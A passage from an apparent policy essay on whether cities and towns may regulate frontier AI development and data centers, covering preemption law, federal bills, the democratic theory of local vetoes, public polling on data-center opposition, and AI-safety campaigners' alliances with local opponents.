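*Glen Oaks* helps New York City because the case involved a global problem, and the owners could not defeat the city's rule just by showing that the state had a plan for the same problem. By the same reasoning, the city could argue that the RAISE Act requires developers to disclose their safety practices, while the city's bill requires someone to check their products, and a company could obey both.

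But New York courts have also struck down local laws where the state regulates a subject in great detail. In *People v. Diack* (2015), the Court of Appeals threw out a Nassau County law that kept registered sex offenders from living near schools. The state had a comprehensive system for deciding where they could live, and the judges inferred that it intended to make those decisions itself. A laboratory challenging a local AI law would compare that system to the RAISE Act, with its detailed duties and specialized office.

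Some of the bills would probably be easier to defend than others. Protections against deepfakes and discrimination have little to do with the RAISE Act. The proposal on AI safety incidents is more open to challenge, because the state will soon have its own reporting system for the most serious ones. A reporting duty in the city's own contracts would be safer, since the city would be acting as a customer. The validation bill is somewhere in between. A developer would argue that the city was banning a model that the state allowed it to release, but *Glen Oaks* shows that New York courts do not treat every stricter local rule as a conflict.

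### States that protect AI from local rules

Some states have gone further than California in limiting their cities. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 overrides local ordinances on the use of AI systems, so an Austin version of New York City's validation bill would almost certainly fail. The law does not clearly cover local rules on training. But another Texas law, from 2023, bars cities from adding their own rules in many fields of state law, including business and commerce, and a laboratory could use it to challenge a training ordinance in Abilene. The city could more easily defend ordinary zoning.

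Montana also protects computer hardware. Its Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, treats owning and using computers for lawful purposes as a right. A government may restrict that right only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative legislators and businesses, has promoted a model bill for similar laws in other states.

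This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply. Under a right-to-compute law, the town would have to show that its rule was necessary, whereas when Cambridge banned chemical weapons testing, the company had to show that there was no conceivable reason for the ban. A 25-megawatt cap might fail if the town could have protected its grid by making the developer pay for new equipment. A ban on frontier training would be even harder to justify, because the town would need evidence that this particular training was dangerous and that no milder rule would be enough.

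The Montana law counts preventing common-law nuisances from data centers as a compelling interest, so a town could still act against a loud generator. The town would have much more trouble justifying a limit on how many chips a quiet building may hold.

### Attempts to override states and cities from Washington

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, set up the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, it also denies states access to part of a federal broadband fund if their AI laws count as too burdensome. The order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it can lead to lawsuits, and a state that needs the money may change its law before losing in court.

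That seems to be roughly what happened when Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, but no court had ruled, so neither suit established that federal law overrides state AI rules. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

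In December 2025, xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which xAI called "trade-secrets-destroying", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The American Bazaar reports that a judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling is preliminary, but it is a good sign for SB 53, which also requires disclosure but lets companies redact trade secrets.

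Congress could settle the matter by statute. Its first major attempt failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later proposals have been narrower and differ in what they would leave to cities.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft on state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that states would have kept their power over the use of AI but lost their power over its development for three years. In return, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. Someone who cared only about frontier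 model safety might reasonably accept that exchange, even though states and cities would lose their power over development.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, would bar new state requirements for developers on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. If the bar also covered cities, as such provisions usually do, it would probably block the New York City validation bill and at least part of the one on safety incidents. But the act would preserve general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, and state purchasing, so zoning and ordinary business taxes would be fairly safe. Bonta's lawsuit also relies on general laws, though OpenAI could object if a judge used them to write detailed rules for its training.

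Trahan has since proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", in which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. New York City's bills might survive if the final text also protected stricter local laws. The approach would not help San Francisco, because SB 53 would still keep the city from regulating catastrophic risk.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel in Washington where the two sides repeated their main arguments. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, warned that companies might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. He wants a single national standard, which a federal floor would not guarantee because states could still add to it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that a three-year freeze is "a lifetime in AI". But he would let the federal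 government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so even he, an opponent of broad preemption, would not leave frontier models entirely to the states.

Alan Butler of EPIC suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have little reason to add much, and companies would get most of the consistency they want. But legislators would first have to agree on which protections are strongest.

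The November elections made a broad ban on state rules less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four more Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and are far short of the two-thirds majorities required to override a veto. Any federal law will therefore probably need some Republican support and Trump's signature.

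As of early December, Trahan had published a summary of her changes but not the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to them. Bills that have not passed also expire when the new Congress begins in January. New York's RAISE Act will almost certainly take effect before Congress decides whether states may keep such laws.

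## Should the residents of one place decide about a technology that affects everyone?

The residents of a township have a strong claim to decide whether a data center should stand beside their homes, but a much weaker claim to decide how quickly the world gets more powerful AI. A single rezoning vote can affect both, and most of the evidence suggests that voters have mainly been thinking about their homes.

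### Who should have a say?

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody can list the affected people in advance, because the list depends on what the voters decide. If Saline Township had kept out OpenAI's campus, few people besides the landowners and the companies might have been affected. Now that the campus is going ahead, a model trained there could help or harm people anywhere. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Since that is impractical, he considered substitutes, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

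Frederick Whelan described a related difficulty in "Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem" (1983). A vote cannot settle who the people are, because someone must first decide who may vote. Suppose residents of neighboring Bridgewater Township wanted a say on the Saline campus. Voters in Saline might exclude them, voters in the whole county might include them, and no further vote could show which electorate was the right one. Existing boundaries don't help much, because surveyors drew most of Michigan's township lines in the nineteenth century, before anyone shared a power grid.

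For noise and well water, a township is about the right electorate, since most of the people affected live there. Electricity costs spread much further. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) describes a study of the power grid in seven states, where regulators approved 130 transmission projects in 2024 solely to connect data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and utilities recovered more than 95 percent of that from all their customers. Residents of a town that bans data centers may therefore still pay to connect one in the next county.

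Saline Township's 2,277 residents are a tiny part of the population affected by a frontier model, about one in 3.6 million of the world's people. San Franciscans are about one in 10,000. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in "Democracy and Proportionality" (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. By that standard, neighbors should have most of the power over a generator's noise, but no more power than anyone else over what OpenAI trains. This is hard to apply because the same building permit may decide both.

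### The case for a local veto

A town that refuses a data center doesn't control what anyone does elsewhere. If Saline Township had won its lawsuit, OpenAI could still have trained the same model in Texas. Similarly, a landlord who won't rent to a casino hasn't banned gambling, and she doesn't need gamblers' permission to refuse.

But a township, unlike a landlord, controls what other people do with their land. The owners of the Saline site wanted the project, and the board overrode them by refusing it. Towns routinely override landowners to protect neighbors from noise or traffic. Doing so for the sake of the whole world is harder to justify, because the whole world did not elect the board. A veto also affects outsiders more when suitable sites are scarce.

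Defenders of local decisions can reply that approvals affect outsiders too. Nobody asked people in Ohio or India before Saline Township settled, and OpenAI's directors decide what to train without a public vote. If the interests of outsiders count against a town's refusal, they should count equally against its consent and against the company's decision. This seems to be the best reply, though it shows only that the alternatives are also undemocratic.

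Local officials may also be the only elected officials acting. Congress had passed no law on frontier development by early December 2026, yet 68 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). This argument for local action is weaker in California, where the state legislature has already acted. Congress may also be making a choice by not regulating, and it represents far more people than a township board does.

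### The case against it

A local veto gives people power because of where they live. San Franciscans have some influence over OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies' founders settled there, and residents of a rural township may have influence because a utility once built a high-voltage line across it. People in Lagos or Manila have no such influence, although a catastrophe could harm them just as badly. They could also lose benefits if a town delayed useful research. In the Annenberg survey, 57 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research.

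Local voters also have little selfish reason to care about a worldwide risk. If the expected harm from a campus were spread evenly over 8.2 billion people, Saline Township's share would be one part in 3.6 million. Residents who cared only about themselves would accept the settlement's $14 million as long as the total expected harm was less than about $50 trillion, more than a third of the world's yearly output. By the same calculation, they would refuse a campus worth $50 trillion to the world if its noise did them slightly more than $14 million of harm.

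Real voters are probably less selfish, or at least harder to buy. In October 2026, the energy and climate news site Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters whether they would accept a one-time cash payment in return for a data center near them. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that a majority would refuse any amount, and that the median amount among those who would accept was around $10,000. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, a developer proposed paying residents $10,000 each, and some compared it to a bribe. But turning down hypothetical money is easy, and people may refuse real money because they hate noise. Clarksville's voters approved bonds for a data center, and Loudoun County relies on data centers for much of its budget.

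A national vote would reduce this problem but not remove it. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so on the same assumptions a Congress that considered only Americans would ignore about 96 percent of the harm.

### What voters thought they were deciding

In a March telephone poll of 1,000 adults, Gallup (2026) found that 71 percent opposed "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", with a margin of error of 4 points, while 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Because the data center question mentioned AI, people might have been objecting to the technology as much as to the building.

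People who oppose AI data centers in their area seem to object mainly to the effects of the data centers rather than to AI itself. In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their views in their own words. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18 percent each naming water and energy. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself.

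Heatmap has repeatedly asked, in the same words, whether people would support or oppose a new data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43 percent were in favor and 42 percent opposed. A year later, three-quarters were opposed, according to NationofChange's report on the poll of 2,045 registered voters (margin of error 2.3 points). *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026), by Heatmap's executive editor, reports that by May the share who said data centers had helped raise electricity prices had risen to 53 percent, from 28 percent the previous August. But 55 percent were also pessimistic about AI's effects on society.

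The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center tried to separate opposition to data centers from fear of AI. Its survey of 1,320 adults, which ended on July 19, found that 61 percent opposed local data centers, up from 49 percent in early 2026. The share who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed, going from 42 to 39 percent. Frequent users of AI were much less worried about its effects on the country, yet 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of people who never used it. This is good evidence that fear of AI was not the main cause of the rise in opposition, though most people answered before they could have heard about the attack on Hugging Face.

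Other researchers think data centers have become a way to object to AI. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that some people with no data center nearby now oppose them because "what they oppose is AI" (*Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, 2026). Bove cites a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm, in which only 8 percent of opponents said they lived near a data center. The poll is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can oppose a proposed data center before it is built, and many don't know what is nearby. Bove also cites a Pew estimate that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a data center.

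Poll results also vary widely. According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 34 percent of Milltown's respondents would oppose a data center near their home, about half the share that Heatmap had found a few weeks earlier. Milltown advises AI companies, but 49 percent of its respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers, a result its clients are unlikely to want. The question wording or answer choices may explain the gap between the two polls.

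In September, The New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters about data centers across the country. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 32 percent named water or the environment as their biggest worry, 18 percent named a general distrust or dislike of AI, and another 10 percent named AI regulation. AI itself was therefore the main concern for a substantial minority, between 18 and 28 percent depending on whether worries about regulation count.

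Ohio voters adopted many of November's limits, and WVXU environment reporter Isabel Nissley connected the results with the cost of living. People in several communities told her they were already making hard choices and feared higher electricity bills. Others mentioned noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy about projects. Barry Blankenship, who organized opposition in Trenton, said the result showed that people "can beat big tech", so resentment of the companies clearly played some part. This evidence comes from interviews, and no exit poll seems to have asked Ohioans why they voted this way.

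### Can a vote about electricity bills count as a vote on AI?

A ban can be legitimate whatever the voters' motives. Residents had the power to decide what their town would host, and they didn't need to know about AI to vote on a charter amendment. But a valid ban on large buildings doesn't prove that residents wanted to slow frontier AI.

Suppose 75 of 100 voters reject a data center, 60 because of their energy bills and 15 because of AI. The developer then promises to pay for all the power equipment, and 40 of the 60 change their minds. The project now wins by 65 to 35, although nobody has changed their opinion of AI. This could realistically happen. In a poll described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, 48 percent of people who had been open to a local data center said they would oppose it if it raised their energy bills by $25 a month.

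A vote in favor is equally hard to interpret. Clarksville's voters agreed to finance a data center, but they may have had no opinion on what anyone would train in it. They also could not accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries.

The objection to secrecy is different because it concerns who gets to decide. Residents who learn of a project three weeks before construction have a complaint about democracy, even if they know nothing about frontier models. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the whole dispute as a contest between democratic institutions and the owners of AI infrastructure. That interpretation fits the anger about secrecy better than the anger about bills.

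A town could learn its residents' views on AI by holding a nonbinding advisory vote. In one such vote, voters in Monroeville, Ohio, rejected data center development by 87 percent. San Francisco could ask its voters whether frontier development should slow down, and SB 53 probably would not prevent this, since an advisory vote is not a rule. A citizen board like the one in Cambridge could also explain its reasons. Either would show outsiders what residents think much more clearly than a cap on megawatts would, though it would show only the views of one city's residents.

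### Should AI-safety campaigners join the opposition?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want to work with opponents of data centers, who are far more numerous. The largest AI safety protest in American history drew about 200 people in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. The previous September, hundreds had come to a single planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan. Almost two-thirds of the speakers there mentioned water, and the developer later withdrew.

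*Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for an alliance. Its author doubts that a data center moratorium is good policy but would tolerate parts of one if it strengthened the opposition to AI. The author suggests adding clauses about untested AI models to local bans to make people think about the subject, even if courts might strike the clauses down. One person replied that a local ban does little about a global risk, because the data center may move to a place with weaker rules. Another thought that people worried about AI were sensible to fight where they had the most power.

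Critics of moratoriums also expect construction to move elsewhere. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points to Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 while the region's computing capacity continued to grow. Large cloud companies have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The example supports the critics' expectation, but it doesn't show that a developer could replace a gigawatt campus without losing time. Local opponents have also stopped individual projects. Understanding AI cites a Heatmap count of more than 25 cancellations in 2025, about 40 percent of the projects that met local opposition.

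Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would avoid some of these problems. It would pause new data center construction nationwide until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Developers could not escape it by moving to another county, and representatives of the whole country would vote on it, with AI as the stated reason. It therefore has a better claim to legitimacy than a town's ban, though it has little chance of passing soon. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* (2026), another LessWrong post, argues that a temporary pause probably would not slow AI much and that the proposal could tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism.

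The two groups also disagree about facts. Many residents fear that data centers will use up their water, but some safety advocates, as well as Understanding AI, think this fear is greatly exaggerated. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a mass movement on AI safety was "likely to be captured by reductive overtones", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has faced some of this pressure. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* estimates that about half of its new members care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The group tries to keep its message on extinction and stick to the facts when people raise data centers.

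In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders accept the complaints about land and energy prices but fear that they distract from the power of AI companies. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) similarly calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut.

An alliance could be honest if each group gave its own reasons. Residents can oppose a campus because of noise while their allies oppose it because of AI. But if campaigners who want to slow AI win votes by repeating claims about water that they don't believe, they cannot fairly present the result as public support for slowing AI. They would also be using residents' local authority for a purpose the residents may not share.
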